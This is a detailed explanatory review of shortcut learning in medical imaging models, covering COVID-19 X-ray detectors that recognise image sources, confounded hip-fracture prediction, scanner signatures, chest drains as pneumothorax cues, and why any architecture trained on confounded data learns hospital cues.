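Roberts and colleagues searched for papers that appeared between January and early October 2020 on machine-learning models for COVID-19 that used chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, judged 415 relevant and reviewed in detail the 61 whose methods were documented well enough. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. The choice of patients carried a high risk of bias in 45 of the 61 papers, and 47 papers reported only an internal test. Roberts and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence and did not show that every model relied on a shortcut.

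Twenty-two of the 61 papers diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays. Most used standard convolutional networks: ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 or VGG-19, Inception and EfficientNet. Three used custom designs and three used hand-designed features. The ResNets and DenseNets had the highest reported accuracies, from 0.88 to 0.99.

COVID-Net is a custom convolutional network from Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the company DarwinAI. They drew up a first design and then used a search program to refine it, requiring a sensitivity and a precision of at least 80% for COVID-19. The final network had 11.75 million weights, about half as many as ResNet-50. On the COVIDx test set, COVID-Net was 93.3% accurate, ResNet-50 90.6% and VGG-19 83.0%. Because all three were trained and tested on COVIDx, the ranking cannot show whether COVID-Net was better at finding disease or at recognising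 the source of an image.

To check for shortcuts, Wang and colleagues mapped the areas that most influenced COVID-Net in several COVID-19 images. They found that these areas lay mainly in the lungs and concluded that the network did not depend on markers or artefacts. However, a cue that affects the whole image, such as contrast, is also present in the lungs, so a map centred on the lungs does not rule out that the network used it.

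Harkness and colleagues retrained three published networks, COVID-Net, DarkCovidNet and CoroNet, on COVIDx to distinguish between COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. The networks were 86% to 88% accurate on the COVIDx test set. On images from a hospital trust in Leeds, DarkCovidNet was 45% accurate, COVID-Net 44% and CoroNet 22%. Labelling every Leeds image as COVID-19 would also have been 45% accurate, since 611 of the 1,369 images showed the disease.

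Shortcuts are probably not the only reason for this drop in accuracy. In COVIDx, "pneumonia" covered many other abnormalities and "normal" excluded them, whereas the Leeds images had more realistic categories. A network that used only the lungs would also have lost accuracy when the categories changed, but probably not so much that it did no better than giving every image the same label.

### Recognising the dataset with the lungs blacked out

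Maguolo and Nanni tested how much a network could learn from these datasets with most of the lungs hidden. They used four collections: the NIH's, Stanford's CheXpert, the children's X-rays and Cohen's COVID-19 images, which then numbered 144. They scaled each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out a 300 × 300 square in the centre. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which collection each image came from.

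AlexNet distinguished Cohen's images from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.928, from the CheXpert images with 0.987 and from the children's images with 0.993. For every pair of the other three collections, the AUC was 0.999. As far as the records allowed, Maguolo and Nanni had put all of each doctor's uploaded images in the same set, either training or test, so recognising individual hospitals would have helped little. When they evened out the contrast, cropped the images and used a smaller black square, the AUCs for Cohen's images fell only to between 0.921 and 0.974.

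In a second experiment, still with the lungs hidden, the researchers trained AlexNet to separate Cohen's images from two of the other collections, then tested it with negative images from the third. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was the NIH's and 0.62 when it was CheXpert. With the children's images, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers divided Cohen's images. Both values are well below 0.5, which means the network usually rated children who were healthy or had other infections as more likely to have COVID-19 than the patients who had it.

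Maguolo and Nanni's explanation is that the network learned to recognise the negative collections and labelled anything unfamiliar as COVID-19. Each negative collection had a common look, while Cohen's images came from all over the world and had none. The first experiment fits this explanation, since AlexNet assigned only 88 of Cohen's 144 images to the right collection but rarely assigned other images to Cohen's. A detector that worked this way would produce false positives at any hospital whose images did not resemble its training negatives.

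These experiments show that the edges of an image are enough to identify its source, but not whether a detector given the whole image uses the edges or the lungs.

### The University of Washington audit

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) addressed that question in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models, and the same instructions can produce different networks because training is partly random. The researchers therefore designed a network representative of those in dozens of papers and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of models to audit. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes this design.

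The researchers trained the models on a dataset that followed the published approach of taking positive and negative images from separate sources. The models did well on unseen images from that dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on an external set meant to represent new hospitals, according to the university's Allen School of computer science. Accuracy can fall on external data for reasons other than confounders, so the researchers also looked for the cues the models were using.

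Saliency maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, other text, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes instead of the lungs. Patient position was another cue. Highlighting of the diaphragm is harder to interpret than highlighting of the text or corners, because the diaphragm's place in the image depends on posture and breathing, which are related to both illness and local practice.

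The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The audited models usually misclassified the altered images, so the generative networks had changed features that the models used. The researchers also swapped the written text between positive and negative X-rays and found that the models' performance depended on it. Swapping text is the more specific test because it leaves the lungs unchanged, whereas a generative network can alter lungs, text and contrast together.

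DeGrave and colleagues expected less confounding in a second dataset, whose images all came from one region, but models trained on it lost a similar amount of performance on external data. Sick and healthy patients from the same region may still have gone to different hospitals, or been X-rayed in different months or on different machines.

### Swapping the sources of sick and healthy patients

Dhont and colleagues measured the effect of image source by reversing it. They combined COVIDx with images from BIMCV, a medical image bank covering 11 centres in Spain's Valencia region. Unlike COVIDx, BIMCV supplied both positive and negative images from the same centres and the same weeks of early 2020. They kept only X-rays taken on the day of a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus.

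Four convolutional networks were trained on positive images from COVIDx and negative images from BIMCV. They were then tested on unseen images from the same sources, and on images with the sources swapped, so that the positives came from BIMCV and the negatives from COVIDx. The networks were also trained on BIMCV alone. The table shows each network's recall for COVID-19.

| Network | COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives: internal test | Same network, sources swapped | BIMCV only: internal test | BIMCV only: tested on COVIDx |
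|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

After the swap, the networks missed at least 92% of the COVID-19 patients. The BIMCV images they were trained on had all been negative, and they still classified BIMCV images as negative when the patients had COVID-19. Unfamiliar machines cannot explain the failure, because the training data had included images from BIMCV.

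Networks trained with the sources the other way round, on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives, also did badly after the swap. Their precision was only 0.30 to 0.44, and their recall was 0.42 to 0.80. With 300 images in each class, these figures imply that every network flagged more than nine in ten of the BIMCV patients who did not have COVID-19. Recall was higher than in the first arrangement because the positive images now came from collections that the networks had never seen, and the networks called many of them positive too.

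Dhont and colleagues also set every pixel outside the lungs to zero before training and testing, which removed markers and text. Networks trained on COVIDx still had an internal recall of 0.80 to 0.87 and did much worse on BIMCV. The researchers attribute this to differences in overall brightness, contrast or noise that their attempt to standardise the images did not remove. But the outline of the lungs also remained, and it could reveal a patient's size or posture.

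### Contrast and sharpness as cues

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) isolated two diffuse cues, contrast and sharpness, in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays without findings from MIMIC-CXR in half and changed either the contrast or the sharpness of one half. They then trained networks, which they called shortcut detectives, to tell the halves apart. Neither half showed disease, so a detective could only learn the planted difference.

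The researchers checked the detectives on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. As expected, the detectives performed near chance at separating the two groups, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers added a difference in contrast or sharpness between the groups, the detectives separated them perfectly.

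On COVIDx, the DenseNet detectives separated COVID-19 from the other images with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast, although they had learned nothing about COVID-19. On three datasets that medical professionals had curated, including BIMCV, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. If the haziness that COVID-19 can cause in the lungs explained the COVIDx result by changing the contrast of the images, the detectives should also have separated the groups in the Detroit data and the other three datasets.

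Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Detroit data, and tested both on the three curated datasets.

| Training data | Internal AUC | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The detectives do not show how much of the COVIDx classifier's perfect internal score came from contrast and sharpness. Neither cue alone was enough for a perfect score, and the classifier could also use markers, text and the patients' ages.

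This version of COVIDx was much larger than the original, with almost 30,000 training images from 16,648 patients. *COVID-Net CXR-2 (2021)* introduced an expanded benchmark of about this size, reported that the patients came from at least 51 countries, and presented their diversity as a strength. However diverse the patients are, source and diagnosis are still linked if the images of sick and healthy people come from different collections.

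### A fair test of the signal in the lungs

Early clinical studies of COVID-19 described hazy patches known as ground-glass opacities, often in both lungs, which a network could learn to recognise. A detector trained on confounded data might therefore use signs of the disease as well as the source of the image. The COVIDx classifier's score of about 0.6 elsewhere is consistent with slight use of these signs.

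Datasets in which image source and diagnosis are not completely confounded give a better idea of how strong the COVID-19 signal in X-rays is. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (Zhang, Tie and colleagues, 2022) trained DenseNet-121 networks on X-rays taken at Henry Ford Health between March and September 2020, all from patients who had a PCR test within a week of the X-ray. The AUC was 0.82 on patients from the following month, and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on BIMCV, Wisconsin and MIDRC data. With the same threshold for all four test sets, the model detected 45% to 52% of the COVID-19 images and correctly classified 91% to 95% of the others as negative.

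Networks trained on only 100 Detroit patients averaged AUCs of 0.70 to 0.73 on the four test sets. The COVIDx classifier, trained on almost 30,000 images, performed worse at outside hospitals, although the two studies selected their test images somewhat differently.

Under one of those selection rules, the 2022 study used a separate network to discard X-rays without abnormalities, on the grounds that they contain no information about the disease. This removed infected patients with clear lungs, whom no model could detect, but also healthy patients with clear lungs, who are the easiest to rule out. The AUC of 0.82 therefore measures how well a model can tell COVID-19 from other causes of an abnormal X-ray, not how well it would screen everyone who comes to a hospital.

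Measured accuracy also depends on how severe the test cases are. Maguolo and Nanni cite a Spanish study whose model was 97% accurate for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones, and could not learn to recognise patients without symptoms. A test set full of severe cases will make any detector look accurate, including one that only recognises bedside X-rays of very ill patients.

A fair test therefore needs positive and negative patients from the same hospitals and months, X-rayed on the same machines. The two groups should overlap in age, X-ray projection and severity of illness, and the negative group should include patients with other lung infections, since doctors need to tell these apart from COVID-19. The same laboratory test should determine both labels, close to the date of the X-ray. Some infections will still be mislabelled, because PCR misses cases. The external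 test set has to meet the same conditions, or a model could do well on it through another shortcut.

Matching images by hospital and month does not remove every confounder. If a hospital sends patients with suspected COVID-19 to a separate ward with its own portable machine, a model can still predict the diagnosis by recognizing which machine took the image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only a prospective study, in which patients are assessed before their test results are known, can establish how well the model works in practice.

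Some detectors have scored higher on external data. *Vision Transformer using Low-level Chest X-ray Feature Corpus for COVID-19 Diagnosis (2021)* reports mean AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 at three outside institutions. These means cover three classes, including normal lungs, so they partly measure an easier task than telling COVID-19 from other infections. On AP images, the AUC for COVID-19 was 0.828, close to the results from Detroit. The study is still evidence that a model can detect much more than an image's source, if each institution's patients with and without COVID-19 were comparable.

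*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* describes a model that identified 17 of 38 infected patients whose X-rays the hospital's radiologists had reported as normal. None of the seven radiologists in the study identified more than two of these patients. The model may have detected changes too faint for people to notice, or it may have used a cue unrelated to the lungs. Comparing these X-rays with normal ones from uninfected patients in the same wards and weeks would help show which explanation is right.

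### Use in hospitals

Hospitals seem to have rarely used these detectors clinically. DeGrave told the Allen School that such use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests and hospitals were wary of liability. Several hospitals deployed COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. Its developers had described it as "by no means a production-ready solution". Between March and May 2020, radiology societies in the United States, Canada and Britain advised against diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays or CT scans alone.

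One model that did go into use at a national COVID-19 screening facility detected pneumonia of any cause rather than COVID-19 specifically, as *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* explains. Its positive training images included 506 from patients with COVID-19 pneumonia and 465 from patients with other kinds, while infected patients without pneumonia counted as negative. Images from COVID-19 patients therefore appeared in both classes, so recognising where or when staff treated such patients would have predicted the label less reliably.

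## Scanner traces, portable machines and chest drains

Confounding can also arise within one health system, as Zech and colleagues' comparison of Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department suggested. A study of hip fractures in the same system measured how much of a model's score can come from which patients go to which departments and machines.

### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from wards, outpatient clinics and emergency departments for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). The X-rays came from 12 machines by four manufacturers. A program used the radiologists' notes to label 779 of the X-rays, or 3%, as showing fractures.

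The researchers also gathered 19 other variables for each image. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, and whether the patient reported pain or a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the examination, including the machine's make and model, the department, the date, the technician, the radiation dose, the waiting times and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

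Inception-v3, a convolutional network that others had trained on everyday photographs, converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The researchers compressed these into ten principal components, the combinations of numbers that vary most from image to image. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict fracture from these components, and a separate one for each of the other variables.

All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture. The researchers kept only the two most common values of variables such as scanner model, so the score of 1.00 is for telling just two scanner models apart. Later work has sometimes misreported this result. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites the study as showing that the scanner's identity predicts hip fracture perfectly,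 but the perfect score was for identifying the scanner from the image.

Most of the 19 variables were correlated with fracture. The process variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 alone, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. These variables can predict fracture because doctors handle a patient differently when they already suspect a broken hip.

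To test whether the image model relied on these correlations, Badgeley and colleagues kept the same model and the same 207 fracture images in the test set, and changed only the images without fractures. They matched each fracture with the most similar fracture-free case, then repeated the matching with more variables each time.

| Images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
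| Random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |

The model did no better than guessing when the patients with and without fractures were alike in every other respect. Matching only on age and sex, the usual precaution, would not have revealed this. Matching on pain, falls and body mass index as well made a difference, partly because it also evened out the fracture rates on the two main machines. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different places.

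The same test had almost no effect on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison images, although fewer variables were available for matching. The Adelaide model had about twice as many training images as the Mount Sinai model, a fracture rate of 12%, partly hand-checked labels and patients from emergency departments only. It also used one network to find the hip joint and a second to examine it at 1024 × 1024 pixels, whereas the Mount Sinai images measured 299 × 299. It is unclear from the comparison which of these differences mattered, but a model can evidently learn to detect the fracture itself.

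The design of the Mount Sinai model probably made it unusually dependent on the machine. The machine accounted for 59% of the variation in the first of the ten components and was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin fracture line contributes little to the variation between whole X-rays, so the compression may have discarded it before training on the labels began. The labeling program also counted a fracture mentioned anywhere in the report, even if the image did not show it. The fall to 0.52 is therefore strong evidence about this model, but a network trained directly on fractures might have kept more of its accuracy.

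Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines the image model's estimate with the patient's age, symptoms and other details, treating the two as independent evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both. The small loss comes from counting some of the same information twice.

### Scanner signatures in every part of the image

Matching works only for variables that a hospital records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can also drop because of signal-level characteristics that clinical records don't include. Hospitals usually record the make of a machine, but they may not record the effects of a software update or a changed noise filter.

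Sharpening, noise suppression and compression alter pixels throughout an image, so a scanner's signature remains even after the laterality marker is covered or the image is cropped to the lungs. The lung-only COVID-19 networks of Dhont and colleagues, which still scored well internally, are probably an example of this.

Researchers have studied the mechanism more closely in everyday photographs, where they can choose the compression and often know the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from those numbers.

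People photograph different things with different cameras, so the classifier could have identified the manufacturer from the subject. To prevent this, the researchers masked the central 95% of every photograph and never used the same photographer's work for both training and testing. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. With every encoder trained on images and captions, the classifier's accuracy was above 20%, and with some it exceeded 30%. These scores are modest, but the classifier had only a narrow border with almost no recognisable content to work from.

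*Invisible Shortcuts*, by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), investigates why networks retain such traces. The researchers recompressed the ImageNet photographs using 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They varied the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

When the settings were random, the network's features predicted them only slightly better than chance. As the link between setting and class grew stronger, the features predicted the setting better, and accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on those with the same artificial link. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern in their five engineered groups.

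The researchers had linked only the JPEG settings to the classes, but the network also became better at predicting how much an image had been resized and which make of camera took it. It had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general. If the same happens with X-rays, a dataset in which only the compression differs between sick and healthy patients could also make a network more sensitive to traces of the X-ray machine.

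The traces are easy for a network to pick up. In all the ResNet-50s that Stojnić and colleagues examined layer by layer, features from the second of five blocks of layers already predicted the JPEG setting well. Predictions got worse in the deepest blocks of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept improving in the network trained with a strong artificial link between the JPEG setting and the label.

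Camera settings and subjects can also be linked without any manipulation. Among about 40 million captioned web photographs with camera data, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. When the researchers selected photographs to strengthen the link between settings and subjects, the settings interfered more with the trained network's recognition of objects.

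None of these experiments used X-rays, so they cannot show how strong the effect is in a hospital. Images from Mount Sinai's two main machines could be separated perfectly, which suggests that X-ray machines can be at least as recognisable as cameras, although visible text and markers may have contributed.

### Chest drains and other cues produced by care

A machine leaves traces on the images of both sick and healthy patients, but a chest drain usually appears only after a diagnosis. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors insert a drain to let the air out, then take more X-rays to check the patient's progress. Those later images are labeled "pneumothorax" and also show the drain.

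In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found the resulting shortcut by having a radiologist review the images a model got wrong. The model was a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained to reproduce CheXNet. Many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the model's AUC was 0.940 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.770 for those without.

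The AUC for all pneumothoraces was 0.87, so the weaker result is not visible in the overall figure. Among the images the model flagged, 90% of those with drains were true cases, compared with 60% of those without. The researchers also grouped the positive images by the network's internal features, without using the drain labels. Drains were present in 17% of the images in the group where the network made many errors, compared with 84% in the group where it made few.

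Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, which is hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If the cases with and without drains were compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 (with drains) and 0.77 (without), weighted by the size of each group. With 80% of cases having drains, this average is 0.91, but the reported AUC is 0.87, which would imply a share of about 60%. The discrepancy casts doubt on how common drains were, but not on the gap in AUC between the groups.

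The gap matters because the model is supposed to help patients without drains. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is already being treated and is at much lower risk. A hospital that bought the model based on its overall AUC would get a tool that works best on patients whose doctors already know the diagnosis and is more likely to miss a pneumothorax in the others.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the experiment on Stanford's CheXpert. Two data science students labelled drains until they had 300 pneumothorax images that showed one. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks and tested how well they distinguished pneumothorax images, with and without drains, from 300 negative images without drains. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those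 without. With 4,000, it was 0.80 and 0.70. Six times as much data improved both scores but narrowed the gap only from 0.10 to 0.08.

The shortcut also appears in recent models. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build a pneumothorax classifier from NIH images in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*. When the agent had no instructions about drains, 40% of the classifier's false positives were images with drains, compared with the 16% expected if drains had no influence. On drain-free images, this version's AUC was 0.817 on a public pneumothorax dataset and 0.701 at a hospital in Nagoya.

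Dermatology has a similar problem with surgical ink, which marks the skin around moles that a doctor already finds suspicious. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested the ink's effect on a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and produced more false alarms, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

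*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* notes that pneumothorax is hard to detect when the patient is lying down, and cites a study in which an AI system did worse on such images than on upright ones. A portable X-ray taken at the bedside can therefore show a faint pneumothorax next to an obvious tube. Using the tube as an indirect cue can then improve a network's predictions more than it would on a clearer image.

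### Cues that remain useful at other hospitals

A hospital's own style of marker stops predicting disease when the model is used at another hospital. Scanner signatures are less predictable because the other hospital may use the same machine for different patients. The signature may then stop predicting disease, still predict it, or predict its absence. Chest drains and portable machines are associated with illness in most hospitals. An external test can therefore expose a model that relies on a local marker, but a model that relies on drains can still score well.

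Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also tested their CheXpert models on NIH images. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for pneumothoraces with drains and from 0.77 to 0.66 for those without. The drain cue transferred to the new institution better than the other features the models had learned to associate with pneumothorax.

In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested a public version of CheXNet at a university hospital in Munich. The test included 6,258 X-rays of patients lying down, 1,476 with a pneumothorax on one side and 4,782 without. Chest tubes appeared in 73.3% of the positive images and 13.1% of the negative ones.

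A rule based only on whether a tube was present would have performed well in Munich, with an AUC of 0.80. This is the mean of 73.3% (positives with a tube) and 86.9% (negatives without one), using the earlier formula for ranking patients by hospital alone. The next table compares this rule with CheXNet, whose scores varied with the size of the pneumothorax.

| Positive images | Negative images | CheXNet | Tube-only rule |
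|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.722–0.818 | About 0.80 |
| With a tube | Without a tube | 0.801–0.875 | 1 |
| Without a tube | With a tube | 0.483–0.593 | 0 |

The last row shows that CheXNet's pneumothorax score depended heavily on tubes. When the sick patients had no tube and the healthy ones did, CheXNet scored close to chance, even for the largest pneumothoraces. On all the images together, it scored somewhat below the 0.889 its developers had reported, a drop that could be mistaken for the ordinary loss at a new hospital.

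Neither the size of the pneumothorax nor the patient's position explains this result, because tubes were about equally common at every size and all the patients were lying down. CheXNet must still have used some signs of the disease, because a model that detected only tubes would have scored 0 in the last row. In that row, the tubes and the signs of disease had opposite effects that roughly cancelled out.

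Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency unit, none of which showed tubes or other foreign material. These X-rays are much closer to the cases where a pneumothorax detector would be useful. CheXNet's AUC was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for radiology residents reading together and 0.837 for residents from other specialties.

A test for this kind of cue has to include patients who have only the cue or only the disease, such as patients with a tube but no pneumothorax and patients with an untreated pneumothorax. Adding more hospitals does not help if tubes and the disease occur together in all of them.

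### Linear probes in MedCLIP

MedCLIP is a newer kind of model that learned from chest X-rays and the text of radiology reports. Other researchers had found that it and five other models of this kind do better on X-rays with drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the layers where shortcuts appear in its image encoder, a ResNet-50. They left the encoder unchanged and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts the diagnosis from the features at that depth.

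The researchers trained the probes to detect pneumothorax in NIH and PadChest images, and enlarged hearts in PadChest images only. They measured each probe's confidence, or how far its probability was from 0.5. In earlier experiments with artificial cues, Boland and colleagues had found that diffuse cues affected confidence in early layers and localised ones in later layers.

The results partly fit this pattern. On the NIH images, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth block and then rose, most for patients with a pneumothorax. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block, as it might with a scanner signature. But the measure does not distinguish a confident "yes" from a confident "no", so higher confidence for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax does not show that the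 drain made the model more likely to predict one.

The difference in AUC on NIH images was also small: 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of 0.028 compared with 0.17 in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The two gaps may not be comparable, because the counts published by Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they compared positive images with drains only to negative images with drains, and positive images without drains only to negative images without drains. In such a comparison, the presence of a drain cannot help the model, so a small gap does not rule out a shortcut.

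The drain labels were unreliable as well. People had labelled the positive images, but a network had labelled the negative ones. The researchers checked five images and found drains in three that the network had marked as having none. The network also marked drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 negative test images, or 46%. That seems far too many, since only 13.1% of the bedridden patients without a pneumothorax in Munich had one. Other studies have the same problem. CheXpert comes without drain labels, and the classifier that *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used to add them had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images.

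The PadChest results by scanner are based on very few cases. The test set had 82 pneumothoraces, 78 from Philips machines and four from Imaging Dynamics machines, so the confidence curve for sick patients on the latter depends on four images.

The published AUCs for the same patients hint more strongly at a scanner shortcut. The AUC was 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics images, but 0.875 on both together. Pneumothorax was about 20 times as common on the Philips machines, so ranking patients by machine alone would give an AUC of 0.73. The figures imply that when a patient with pneumothorax was imaged on a Philips machine and a patient without it on an Imaging Dynamics machine, the model ranked the pair correctly between 94% and 99% of the time. When both were imaged on Philips machines, it did so 80% of the time.

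All these patients came from one Spanish hospital, and the pattern resembles the one Zech and colleagues found when they pooled two hospitals. But if the Spanish hospital used the Philips machines for sicker patients, the pattern could instead reflect clearer lungs in the healthy people scanned on the other machines.

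## Why a different architecture learns the same cue

Researchers have found shortcuts in DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, which are all convolutional networks. A vision transformer processes an image quite differently, so one might hope that it would learn the disease where a convolutional network learned the hospital. The argument against expecting this has five premises:

1. Every architecture in common use can read the cue from the pixels.
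2. The cue predicts the label in the training data.
3. The training loss rewards any information that predicts the label, whatever its cause.
4. No common architecture has a built-in preference for lesions over markers.
5. Researchers usually compare architectures on test images with the same confounding as the training images, so the comparison cannot expose the shortcut.

If an image reveals which hospital it came from and using that information lowers the loss, training tends to produce a network that uses it. An architecture built to favor lesion features could counteract this, but only a test on data without the confounding would show whether it did.

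### Reading the source from the pixels

Zech and colleagues' source classifier was a DenseNet-121. It could recognise the NIH from a fraction of the image; on average, each of 35.7 of the 49 squares was enough on its own. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on the same kind of task. They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four public collections (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest), converted all the files to the same format and size, and kept each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set.

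Dack and Dai also removed the obvious cues. In one version, they cropped each X-ray to the lungs and put black patches over the top two corners. In another, they kept only the lungs, heart and large vessels. The last two versions contained no X-ray pixels, only the shapes of the organs or their outlines, drawn by a separate network. The table gives the average F1 scores in per cent, where guessing would score about 25.

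| Version of the image | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped to the lungs, top corners black | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Lungs, heart and large vessels only | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Organ shapes | 85.5 | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Organ outlines | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

The transformer scored lowest every time, but it still identified the source correctly nine times in ten, which is enough information for a shortcut. The results for outlines are the most surprising, because an outline has no text, noise or contrast. Differences between outlines must come from the patients, from how staff positioned them, or from how the separate network drew organs in each collection's images. Some of the signal in the other versions may come from how the images were prepared. Two collections were already in JPG format, so saving all four as JPGs may have compressed those two twice.

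In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), five architectures learned to tell which of three large web collections an ordinary photograph came from. AlexNet was right 77.8% of the time and the other four more than 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. A convolutional network with only 7,000 weights, about 0.03% as many as ResNet-50, still reached 72.4%. Recognising a source therefore takes little capacity, and larger networks of any common design should be able to do it.

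### The link between hospital and label

The way a dataset is assembled determines whether the hospital predicts the label, regardless of which network is trained on it. In the images that Zech and colleagues pooled, the hospital predicted other findings besides pneumonia. Consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills part of the lung, had a prevalence of 59.7% at Mount Sinai and 4.2% at the NIH. Enlarged hearts were also more common at Mount Sinai, at 33.7% against 2.5%, while nodules were more common at the NIH, at 5.6% against 1.3%. Any network that recognises the hospital can therefore improve its predictions for several findings, by raising some and lowering others.

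This premise is false for some datasets. If the proportion of sick patients is the same in every hospital's data, knowing the hospital alone doesn't help a model predict the label, so the argument is no reason to expect a shortcut based on the hospital.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose that a share q of all the images that look like a given X-ray carry the label. If the network outputs p for such images, its average loss on them is

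−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's output equals the true share of positives among images like this one. Statisticians call a model that does this for every image the Bayes-optimal predictor. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that the goal of standard training is this predictor, whichever features it depends on.

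Now suppose the image shows the lungs, ℓ, and also reveals the hospital, h. Bayes' theorem splits the best prediction into two parts. It is simplest in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

ln [P(disease | ℓ, h) / P(no disease | ℓ, h)] = ln [P(ℓ | disease, h) / P(ℓ | no disease, h)] + ln [P(disease | h) / P(no disease | h)].

The next step needs an assumption, which is that lung evidence means the same at both hospitals. In other words, a given appearance of the lungs is as common among the sick patients of one hospital as among those of the other, and the same holds for the healthy patients. The hospital then drops out of the first term on the right, and

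log-odds of disease = evidence from the lungs + log-odds of disease at that hospital.

The best prediction does not depend on the model's architecture. A convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same images with the same loss therefore have the same best prediction, which depends partly on which hospital an image came from.

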